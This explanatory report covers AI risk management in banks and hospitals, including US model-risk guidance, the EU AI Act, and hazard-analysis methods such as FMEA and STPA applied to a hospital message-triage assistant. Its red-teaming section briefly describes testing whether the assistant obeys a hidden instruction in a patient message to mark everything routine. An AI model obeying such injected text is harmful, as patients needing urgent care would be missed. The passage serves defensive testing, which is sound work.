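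In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks to validate their models in three ways, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists as conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

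The guidance never applied to hospitals, but each of its three checks would have caught something in Epic's sepsis model. Reviewing conceptual soundness means checking whether a model's design makes sense, and reviewers might have noticed that Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's response and used antibiotic orders as an input. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, as the Michigan researchers later did. Ongoing monitoring would have detected the surge in alerts at the start of the pandemic. Reviewing conceptual soundness is much harder with a large language model, since nobody can fully explain why it sorts a message as it does. The other two checks require only the model's answers and a record of what happened to the patients.

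SR 11-7 also recommended "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. According to Orrick, the agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. JPMorgan Chase had model reviewers in 2012, a year after the guidance appeared, but they lacked influence. Its Chief Investment Office adopted a new model that year for estimating how much its trades could lose in a day, and the estimate fell by about half. The bank's own investigation later found that the office had pressed the reviewers to hurry. The model they approved relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the trades. The model made the trades look safer as they grew, though it did not cause the losses.

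### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods, which excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

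Banks have more freedom in how they manage the models that remain. The old guidance detailed separate reporting lines and pay for the people who validate models. Orrick notes that under the new text, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from a threshold of $1 billion in the old guidance. They promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

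American Banker grants supporters of the exclusion that SR 11-7 was written for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Not all bankers had wanted a narrower scope. Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had told the White House's science office that applying the existing guidance more broadly could help earn public trust in AI.

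The agencies had a fair point about validation schedules, since a six-month review is of limited use for a model that changes every two months. But the basic principles of SR 11-7 do not depend on a stable technology. A bank can still compare a chatbot's answers with the facts, give an independent person the power to object, and keep checking. Rapid change makes continued checking more important. Orrick advises banks to rely on their broader risk management for the excluded systems, so a bank that already manages risk well may notice little difference.

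### Examiners begin asking about AI

In April the agencies also promised a formal request for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds of AI that the new guidance leaves out. After the start of May, the OCC was still promising it "in the near future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to raise AI in every routine examination. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they were asking about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts, and had not required any particular practices.

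On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a framework for examining AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. The conference's members supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It covers generative AI, which *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasts with the exclusion of generative AI at the federal level. A week later, state attorneys general asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

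On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework to help its examiners assess AI in banks. The title follows an executive order from that autumn and is misleading. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the OCC uses it for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, even a simple program that detects fraud. The agency prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

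The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. They cover most of what a bank would already expect, such as data governance, testing, vendors and internal audit. One component, on human review, distinguishes two arrangements. Morrison Foerster explains that with a human "in the loop", someone approves each output or action before it takes effect. A human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. The hospital's nurses are on the loop at best, because they see a message only after the assistant has put it in a queue. If they rarely look at the routine queue, they are not on the loop either.

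The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bad lending decision is still a credit risk when an AI system makes it. Banks need not set a separate limit for AI risk, although the OCC suggests a board may want one. The framework sets no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

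The framework may still change what banks do. Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it is not binding. SR 11-7 was guidance too, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule. A bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer. But a bank that prepares badly has broken no rule, and its customers cannot rely on the framework in court.

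### Risks from the vendor and risks from the deployer

Banks and hospitals often buy models that they cannot inspect. Under the 2026 guidance for banks, the principles of model risk management still apply when a developer will not provide the information a bank requests. To apply those principles, a deployer has to know which risks come with the product and which the deployer creates.

Researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) distinguished "embedded" from "enacted" AI risks after 62 interviews with data and technology executives. As Stackpole describes their work, embedded risks come with the model and include errors in its training data, false statements that sound plausible, and changes in behaviour after a vendor's update. Enacted risks come from the company's own choices about instructions, data, safeguards and permissions.

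The hospital assistant's tendency to read a heart attack as indigestion is an embedded risk. Suppose a manager, worried about the nurses' workload, also tells it to keep the urgent queue below 900 messages a month. If 1,000 urgent messages arrive each month, an assistant that obeyed would have to put at least 100 of them in the routine queue, even if it recognised every one as urgent. The manager's instruction creates an enacted risk, which no amount of testing by the vendor would reveal.

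For embedded risks, the CISR researchers recommend independent evaluation and contracts that require vendors to be open and to announce changes. For enacted risks, they recommend internal rules and technical controls. They also warn of "autonomy creep", in which a company lets agents do more and more without adding oversight. The hospital's assistant might start by sorting messages, then cancel duplicate appointments, and a year later reschedule operations, without anyone having decided to give it that much control.

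The interviews are a reasonable basis for listing kinds of risk, but they cannot show how common each kind is or whether the remedies work. The researchers also spoke to executives, who may know less than nurses about how people actually use a tool. Some failures belong to both groups. If a vendor's update makes the model follow instructions more strictly, the manager's careless limit of 900 could suddenly become dangerous. The vendor and the hospital could foresee this only by talking to each other, because the vendor would know about the update and the hospital about the instruction.

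### Sorting by consequence

An organisation with dozens of AI systems cannot examine them all equally closely. The OCC suggests that banks may sort their AI systems by the potential consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how much the system decides or does by itself) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

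This method suits harms that are hard to forecast, because a deployer can often work out the worst a system could do without knowing how it will fail. An agent that pays refunds from an account holding $50,000 can wrongly pay out at most $50,000 before someone refills the account, whether because of a programming error, fraud or a bad update. The hospital's assistant can misplace at most 1,000 urgent messages a month. These limits are less reliable when systems affect one another, such as when cancelling an appointment also cancels a patient's transport.

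Sorting AI uses by consequence also saves effort. A hospital that tested its newsletter tool as thoroughly as its message assistant would have less time to test the assistant. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

Letting a company rate its own systems is a weakness, because a manager who wants a quick launch has a reason to describe the consequences as mild. If human oversight counts toward the rating, the manager can also move a system to a lower tier by adding a reviewer on paper. Hospital staff left most of the Epic model's alerts unacknowledged, so having a person in the process is weak evidence that anyone is checking the system. It would be safer to sort a system as if nobody were checking it, and to lower its tier only after measuring how many errors the reviewers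 catch.

Broad tiers can also hide large differences between systems. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when investors and regulators treated everything with a AAA rating as low risk. The label covered both the debts of sound companies and complicated bundles of mortgage loans, which behaved very differently when house prices fell. If a hospital puts 40 systems in its middle tier, staff may likewise stop asking how those systems differ.

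### Sorting by listed purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies mainly on lists to sort AI uses. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk. The high-risk class covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes in eight areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The listed purposes include judging whether a person can repay a loan, but not detecting financial fraud.

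The EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. They must follow the instructions of the provider, the Act's term for the developer, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. For the high-risk uses the Act lists, they must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how most of these systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. Deployers that break the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

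Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

With a fixed list of high-risk uses, like the one in the EU AI Act, companies know in advance which uses carry extra duties, and the same list applies to every company. A bank cannot avoid the duties for credit scoring by deciding that its own system is harmless, although the Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The list is also based on harm to people, whereas a company that sorts uses by consequence may be thinking mostly of its own losses.

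Somebody has to foresee a use before it can go on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission can add uses, but that takes far longer than it takes a company to find a new use for a language model. It can also be unclear whether the list covers a particular system. For example, it includes systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage". Lawyers could argue about whether that covers an assistant that sorts ordinary messages, a few of which turn out to be emergencies, or whether the sorting only prepares for a nurse's decision. The legal classification doesn't change the danger to a child with chest pain.

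The Act also makes a deployer responsible for any new purpose it gives a system. If a hospital used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, it could legally become the provider and take on the developer's much heavier duties. This rule gives legal weight to the CISR researchers' distinction, because the hospital's own choice would have created the risk.

Deployers can sort AI systems using both a legal list and their own review of what each system can do. A listed system gets at least the treatment the law requires. The deployer then reviews every system, listed or not, and treats the dangerous ones more strictly.

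### Ranking three hospital systems

Suppose the hospital group has three systems to sort. The first is the message assistant. The second is a drafting tool that uses the most advanced language model on the market to help managers write internal memos, but cannot open patient records or send anything. The third is a refund agent in the billing office, a short program with fixed rules. When it finds two payments for the same bill, it refunds one to the patient without human approval.

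The refund agent is easy to understand, and it works perfectly for a year. Then the company that processes the hospital's card payments changes its software, and every payment appears in the records twice. The hospital takes 1,500 payments a day, averaging $80, and the agent refunds them all. That costs $120,000 a day, or $360,000 if nobody notices for three days. The hospital can ask for the money back, but some patients will have spent it, and a demand for payment will frighten others while they are ill. The drafting tool makes more and stranger mistakes than the agent, but a manager reads each memo before anyone acts on it.

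The safety team scores each system from 1 to 3 on the OCC's three factors, with 3 the most worrying.

| System | Possible harm | Freedom to act | Lack of human checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message assistant | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Refund agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Drafting tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The simple agent ranks far above the advanced model, as in the OCC's example. But the totals also wrongly put the agent above the message assistant, even though the agent's worst refund error would lose money and the assistant's worst sorting error could kill someone. This happens because adding the scores lets a high score for freedom to act offset a lower score for harm. The team can avoid this by using the harm score to set a minimum tier, which the other two scores can raise but not lower.

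Under that rule, the message assistant goes in the top tier whatever its other scores. The refund agent starts in the middle tier but moves to the top because it can act without checks. The hospital could bring it back down by limiting automatic refunds to $5,000 a day and having a clerk approve the rest. Three days of the same fault would then cost at most $15,000, provided the clerk reviewed the extra refunds before approving them.

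The EU's list would give a different result. It might include the message assistant, but it has no entry for refunds or internal memos. The refund agent may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. The US guidance of April 2026 would not cover it either, since a set of fixed rules is not a "model" and the guidance excludes agentic AI. A company that built its inventory only from legal definitions could therefore leave out the system that lost it $360,000.

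The ranking holds only while the systems keep the same permissions. If the group lets the drafting tool answer patients' messages, a wrong answer could persuade someone having a stroke to stay at home. The tool would then belong in the top tier, even though its model and error rate had not changed. The team should therefore reassess a system's tier before any change to its purpose, data or permissions takes effect.

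## Finding hazards with methods from safety engineering

The hospital group has placed the message assistant in its top tier, so it has to work out how the assistant could harm a patient. Other industries have methods for this that take from an afternoon to several months. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. It advises companies to combine several, because each has a different focus. A team can begin with the quickest technique and move on to longer ones where the possible harm justifies the time.

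### Checklists and harm taxonomies

Checklists became standard in aviation after 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew forgot to release a lock on the controls. For a hazard checklist, experts in a field write questions about what tends to go wrong, and each team answers them for its own system.

A harm taxonomy is a list of harms sorted into types. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) uses the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which has five types. The hospital group could turn each type into a question.

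| Type of harm | Meaning | Question for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | People lose access to opportunities or support | Do patients who can only telephone now wait longer? |
| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | Does the assistant miss more emergencies when patients write in a second language? |
| Interpersonal | People lose privacy, control or well-being | Can a parent who shares an account read what a teenager wrote? |
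| Representational | The system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group | Does the assistant treat women's chest pain as anxiety? |
| Social system | Society as a whole suffers, for example through deeper inequality | Do clinics in poor areas lose nurses because they have the assistant? |

This takes an afternoon, and a team of English-speaking engineers might not otherwise have thought of second languages. But a taxonomy gives only the outcome. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a risk scenario has to set out each step from hazard to harm. The team can't learn from the words "loss of privacy" that parents and teenagers share accounts, so someone present has to know it already.

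In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether a taxonomy helps people think of harms, though they were mainly testing their own tool, Farsight. The tool reads the instructions a developer is writing for a language model, shows news reports of related incidents, and suggests uses, affected people and possible harms. First, 42 Google employees each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined a different program with help. A third of them used Farsight, a third a simpler version of it, and a third a document combining Shelby's taxonomy with a Microsoft guide. Finally, they listed harms for an article summariser without help.

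People who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had at the start, and those who used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who used the document listed slightly fewer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that reading it tired some of them. At first, most of Farsight's users thought about harms by starting from faults in the software, but afterwards more of them started from who would use it and for what.

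On average, raters judged the additional harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. This finding is weak because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The study is good evidence that people can quickly learn to list more harms, but not that they learned to list the important ones.

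### Past incidents

The aviation industry has also long studied accidents to prevent new ones. AI teams can now do something similar with public collections such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. A team looks for incidents involving systems like its own, works out what allowed each one to happen, and checks whether the same conditions exist in its own organisation. By studying the Epic sepsis model, the hospital group would learn to ask whether staff act on the software's output.

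Relevant incidents in other fields are harder to recognise. A search for "patient messages" would not find the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote workers could answer. Yet the hospital's nurses could face the same problem if a flu outbreak tripled the number of urgent messages.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that matches products with incidents, drawing on records of 10,443 products and 2,034 incidents. It compares a product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the wording suggested a dispute about the images Adobe used to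 train an image generator.

The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to judge which program's suggestions were more relevant to 50 products. It preferred those from RiskLens in 86% of 246 comparisons. After 21 people had tried the system, the researchers added 13 features that these users thought were missing, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria.

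GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so its evaluation of the system was not fully independent. However, a human rater agreed with it on 86% of 50 sampled comparisons. The 21 users rated their own risk plans more highly after using RiskLens, but there was no control group, and the extra hour they spent on the plans might explain the improvement. Tang and colleagues also tested RiskLens on 150 products released after its training data ended, and GPT-4o preferred its suggestions about as often as before. They did not check whether any of those products later had an incident like the one suggested. Searching past incidents also cannot find kinds of failure that have never happened or been reported.

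### Scenario workshops

Military planners developed scenario analysis in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it popular with businesses in the 1970s. Participants imagine how events might unfold and look for harm along the way. Koessler and Schuett contrast this with the fishbone method, in which a team starts from a harm and works backwards by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?"

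In the structured what-if technique, which comes from the chemical industry, a facilitator goes through a single process step by step and asks what would happen if something departed from normal. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a workshop using this technique for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer identified 61 risks in two hours.

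The hospital group might invite two nurses, a receptionist, an IT technician and a patient. When the facilitator asks, "What if someone writes on behalf of another person?", the receptionist may mention that mothers often write about their children from their own accounts. If the assistant uses the account holder's medical record to judge urgency, it will assess a baby's fever as if the patient were a healthy 35-year-old woman. An engineer would be unlikely to think of that, but a receptionist sees such messages every day. A workshop will miss hazards that only people who were not invited know about.

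### Red-teaming

Armed forces use red teams to play the enemy in exercises, and computer-security specialists adopted the practice to test whether an attacker could break into a network. AI companies use the term more loosely. Koessler and Schuett note that the term also covers attempts to make a model produce harmful output, which they think "boundary or stress testing" would describe better. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) criticizes the field for relabeling risk assessment as red-teaming. If a vendor reports that it has red-teamed its model, the hospital group should ask who tested it, what they tried to do, and for how long.

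For its own exercise, the group would choose a few harms and give testers a copy of the assistant that is not connected to real patients. One tester might write as a man too embarrassed to admit that he has chest pain. Another might send a message with a hidden instruction to mark everything that follows as routine. The testers would record each attempt and repeat the successful ones after the vendor makes changes.

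A red team can show that the assistant obeys a hidden instruction, while a workshop can only suggest that it might. But red-teaming doesn't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. If testers get 30 of 500 contrived emergencies into the routine queue, that does not mean the assistant will miss 6% of real ones. And if they get none through, another tester might still succeed the next day. Red teams also usually concentrate on the software, so they are unlikely to find out what nurses do with the queues.

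### FMEA

The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1940s, and the space, nuclear and car industries later adopted it. A team lists everything a system has to do and the ways each function could fail, known as failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and any existing control.

The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity runs from trivial to catastrophic, and occurrence from very rare to very frequent. The detection score is higher when existing controls are less likely to catch the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers. Part of the hospital group's table might look like this.

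| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Ignores an attached photo | A nurse learns late of a spreading infection | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Sort the message | Marks an urgent message as routine | A patient may wait until the next day | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Sort the message | Marks a routine message as urgent | A nurse loses a few minutes | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
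| Label the topic | Chooses the wrong label | A clerk has to correct it | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |
| Deliver the message | Stops during a network failure | Nobody sees new messages | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

FMEA is good at finding failures in individual steps, including dull ones that a brainstorming group might skip, such as the ignored photo. It also leaves a record that the next team can check. It works less well for the language model itself, because nobody can divide the model into parts with separate jobs, as an engineer can with a pump. The team can list what the assistant is supposed to do, but not the internal faults that might prevent it. Because the team considers one failure at a time, it may also overlook harm that comes from several people and programs each doing what they should.

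### Why multiplying the scores misleads

In the table, a missed emergency and a wrong topic label both have a priority number of 189, so a team that worked strictly by that number would treat them as equally urgent.

The scores are ranks, so they show order but not the size of the differences. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but it does not necessarily mean three times as much harm.

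Suppose that an occurrence score of 3 stands for one message in 5,000 and a score of 9 for one in 20. Each month, 20 emergencies go into the wrong queue and 5,000 messages get the wrong label. Wrong labels are 250 times as common, but their occurrence score is only three times as high. The severity score for a possible death is also only three times the score for a minute of a clerk's time. Multiplying the scores therefore gives the same result for 20 patients in danger as for about 83 hours of clerical work.

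Teams often make this worse by setting a cut-off and acting only on failures above it. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* reports that this practice is typical in radiotherapy and that 48 of 62 studies had used FMEA. With a cut-off of 200, the hospital group would do nothing about missed emergencies.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) gives a real example from a lung cancer service at an English hospital. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 40. Unnecessarily coaching patients to control their breathing scored 5, 8 and 10, which multiply to 400.

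As a simple remedy, they also tried subtracting one from each score and writing the three digits side by side, with severity first. Treating the wrong patient became 911 and needless coaching became 479. By the same method, the hospital's missed emergency becomes 826 and the wrong label 286. Like letting the harm score set a system's minimum tier, this prevents a frequent nuisance from outranking a rare disaster.

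Reordering the digits does not make the scores more reliable. When members of the radiotherapy team scored 34 failures separately, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale. They settled the differences in a meeting, but the agreed scores were not necessarily more accurate.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft and spacecraft, where accidents can happen without anything breaking. A team using STPA studies who or what controls each process and how that control could become unsafe, instead of listing parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages that the hospital group could follow for its assistant.

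The analysis starts with the losses to be prevented and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the loss is avoidable injury to a patient, and the hazard is that a patient needs care and no clinician knows it.

Next, it draws the chain of control:

Assistant → puts the message in a queue → Nurse → reads it and advises → Patient

The team draws a manager, who decides how many nurses work on the queues, above the nurse. It also draws the information that should travel back: patients' reports on whether they are getting better, nurses' reports of sorting errors, and figures for the manager on how quickly nurses answer.

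In the third stage, the team asks whether each action could cause harm if somebody leaves it out, does it wrongly, does it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. For the action "nurse reads a routine message", the nurse might never open the message, skim it, read it the next day, or stop halfway down the queue when her shift ends.

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. For example, nurses could start reading some messages the next day for quite ordinary reasons. Before the hospital had the assistant, they read every message the day it arrived, because any of them could be an emergency. Now only about one in 5,000 messages in the routine queue is urgent, so the nurses together find fewer than one a day. The manager sees that they clear the urgent queue within an hour and moves one nurse to another department. The others start leaving the routine queue until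 morning.

No part of the system has failed. The assistant still catches 98% of emergencies, the nurses deal with urgent messages first, and the manager has sent staff where the figures showed a need. But the assistant misplaces 20 emergencies in a typical month. Nurses used to find 15 of them in time, and now all 20 patients wait overnight. Even correct sorting can lead to harm. Suppose a man with one day's insulin left asks for more. His request is routine if a nurse reads it that afternoon, but by the following afternoon he will have run out.

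The FMEA table would not have revealed this. The team gave missed emergencies a detection score of 7 because they assumed that nurses read the routine queue the same day. Once the nurses stop doing so, the score should be 10 and the priority number 270, but nobody has a reason to revisit the table.

STPA can also help identify a remedy. The drawing shows that the manager gets no information about waiting times in the routine queue, so the group could display the age of the oldest unread message and require nurses to empty the queue every day.

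The analysis does not estimate how likely these hazards are, and it covers only what the team includes in its diagram. If the diagram leaves out the telephone line, nobody will ask whether patients have stopped calling because they trust the messages to reach someone.

### Trials of FMEA and STPA on AI

People who work on AI risks seem to like both methods in principle. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. The researchers explained each method for about five minutes, then discussed it with them for ten. The practitioners valued the methods' structure, but thought that FMEA didn't sufficiently cover how people use a system and that STPA would need more cooperation between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants wanted concrete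 evidence that STPA worked before they explored it. These were first impressions from people without experience in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of whether the methods would be adopted than of how well they work.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers then applied both methods to a system that generates images from text. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who built or evaluated such systems. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For the preparation of training data, FMEA identified 22 failures and STPA identified 22 unsafe actions.

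Both analyses found that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filter requirements too late for another to build the filters. STPA is designed to find this kind of hazard. But the same person led both analyses, so one list of hazards could easily have influenced the other. The researchers present the results as an illustration rather than a complete analysis.

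Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company and identified technical, human and organisational causes of possible harm. He did not try another method on the same case, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to examine the reliability of a service. They found defects, and concluded that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If they are right, the pilot took little work relative to the potential benefit. But they made that judgement after the incidents, when it is easier to see how an analysis would have prevented them.

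### Bow-tie analysis

Shell and other oil companies made bow-tie analysis common in the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A bow-tie takes less time than a full STPA, but it is most useful once a team knows which hazards matter.

The team draws a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with the event it fears in the middle. It lists the causes on the left, with the barriers that should stop each one from leading to the event. It lists the consequences on the right, with the measures that could still prevent or reduce the harm.

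For the hospital group, the event in the middle is an urgent message going into the routine queue. One cause on the left is a patient describing a heart attack as indigestion. The barrier is a short form on which every patient answers questions about pain, breathing and bleeding before writing a message. Another cause is a vendor update that changes the sorting, and the barrier is to test the update on 1,000 past urgent messages before it goes live. A third cause is a manager's instruction to keep the urgent queue short, which the safety team can block if it has to approve every change to the assistant's instructions.

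On the right, one consequence is that the patient gets worse while waiting. If nurses read the routine queue every day, they may still find the message in time. Another consequence is that the patient takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An automatic reply can tell patients when to call an ambulance instead of waiting.

A bow-tie diagram makes gaps easy to see. The team may notice that it has no barrier for messages in Polish, or that most patients on the right side of the diagram depend on a nurse having time to read the queue. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-tie analysis but only "encourage" STPA. They list simplicity among the bow-tie's advantages, and a manager can understand the diagram in a few minutes.

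The bow-tie's simplicity is also a weakness, because the diagram shows each barrier on its own line, as if the barriers worked independently. A flu outbreak could bring in thousands of extra messages while keeping a third of the nurses at home, which would fill both queues and remove the people who were supposed to empty them. Engineers can examine such combinations more carefully with fault trees, which also let them calculate probabilities. A bow-tie also leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of.

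### Comparing predictions with incidents

A long list of hazards can still miss harms that later occur. The studies by Wang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues, and Mylius did not follow an AI system into use to check for such omissions.

Hospitals have come closer to properly testing these methods. Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their FMEA with the incidents staff reported over two years, during which the service treated 750 patients. The team had listed 36 failures in about 30 hours of staff time. Of the 38 reported incidents, 13 (34%) matched nothing on the list. Most of those 13 were mundane. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff forgot or failed to take. In another case, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

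A team studying a new AI system would probably do worse. The radiotherapy service was already running, so staff may have remembered some of the incidents when they made their list. Some entries were also broad enough to match many different errors. Staff reported incidents voluntarily, and the unreported ones might have matched the list better or worse. None of the 38 incidents was serious, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether FMEA can predict rare disasters.

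Potts and colleagues tested whether two methods would find the same risks. On the day of the what-if workshop, a second group with the same mix of jobs carried out a healthcare version of FMEA on the warfarin service. They identified 72 risks in six hours, including lunch. Fewer than half the risks on either list were also on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the problems the service had already found through incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

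The difference may have come from the people as much as from the methods. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two groups used FMEA on the same process, and their lists had few risks in common. A hospital that can spare ten people for a day may therefore learn more from two separate groups of five than from one group of ten. It should not treat one group's list as complete.

The hospital group can also test its predictions by saving a dated copy of its hazard list before launch and comparing every later incident with that copy. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to their FMEA after making this comparison. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic where a safety officer checked new reports for failures missing from the FMEA.

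Suppose the hospital group records 40 incidents in six months, 15 of which were not on its list. If 12 of those 15 happened during shift handovers, the team has probably spent too much time with the vendor's engineers and too little with the nurses. It can correct that before analysing the next system.

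## Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is

To decide which of the listed hazards deserve the most attention, the hospital group has to estimate how often each one will lead to harm and how bad the harm will be. Engineers with twenty years of records can count past failures, but a hospital with a new AI system usually has only test results, and even the best result shows only that nothing went wrong during the test.

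### What a clean test proves

Suppose the vendor releases a better version of the assistant. The safety team runs it on 3,000 past messages that nurses judged urgent, and it sorts every one correctly. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because those messages may not have included any that trigger a rare failure.

The team can work out how high the rate could be. If the assistant misses a share p of urgent messages, the chance that it sorts one correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it sorts n in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

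(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that if the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of n trials would have no failures.

If the test finds no misses among 3,000 urgent messages, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.1%. The hospital group receives 12,000 urgent messages a year, so this result is still consistent with up to 12 misses a year. A single miss in the test would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 urgent messages with no misses. That is 30 months of traffic, and nurses would have to read 3 million messages to find the urgent ones.

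The 0.1% is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is higher because they contain fewer messages. If only 60 of the 3,000 messages were in Polish, the limit for Polish speakers is 5%.

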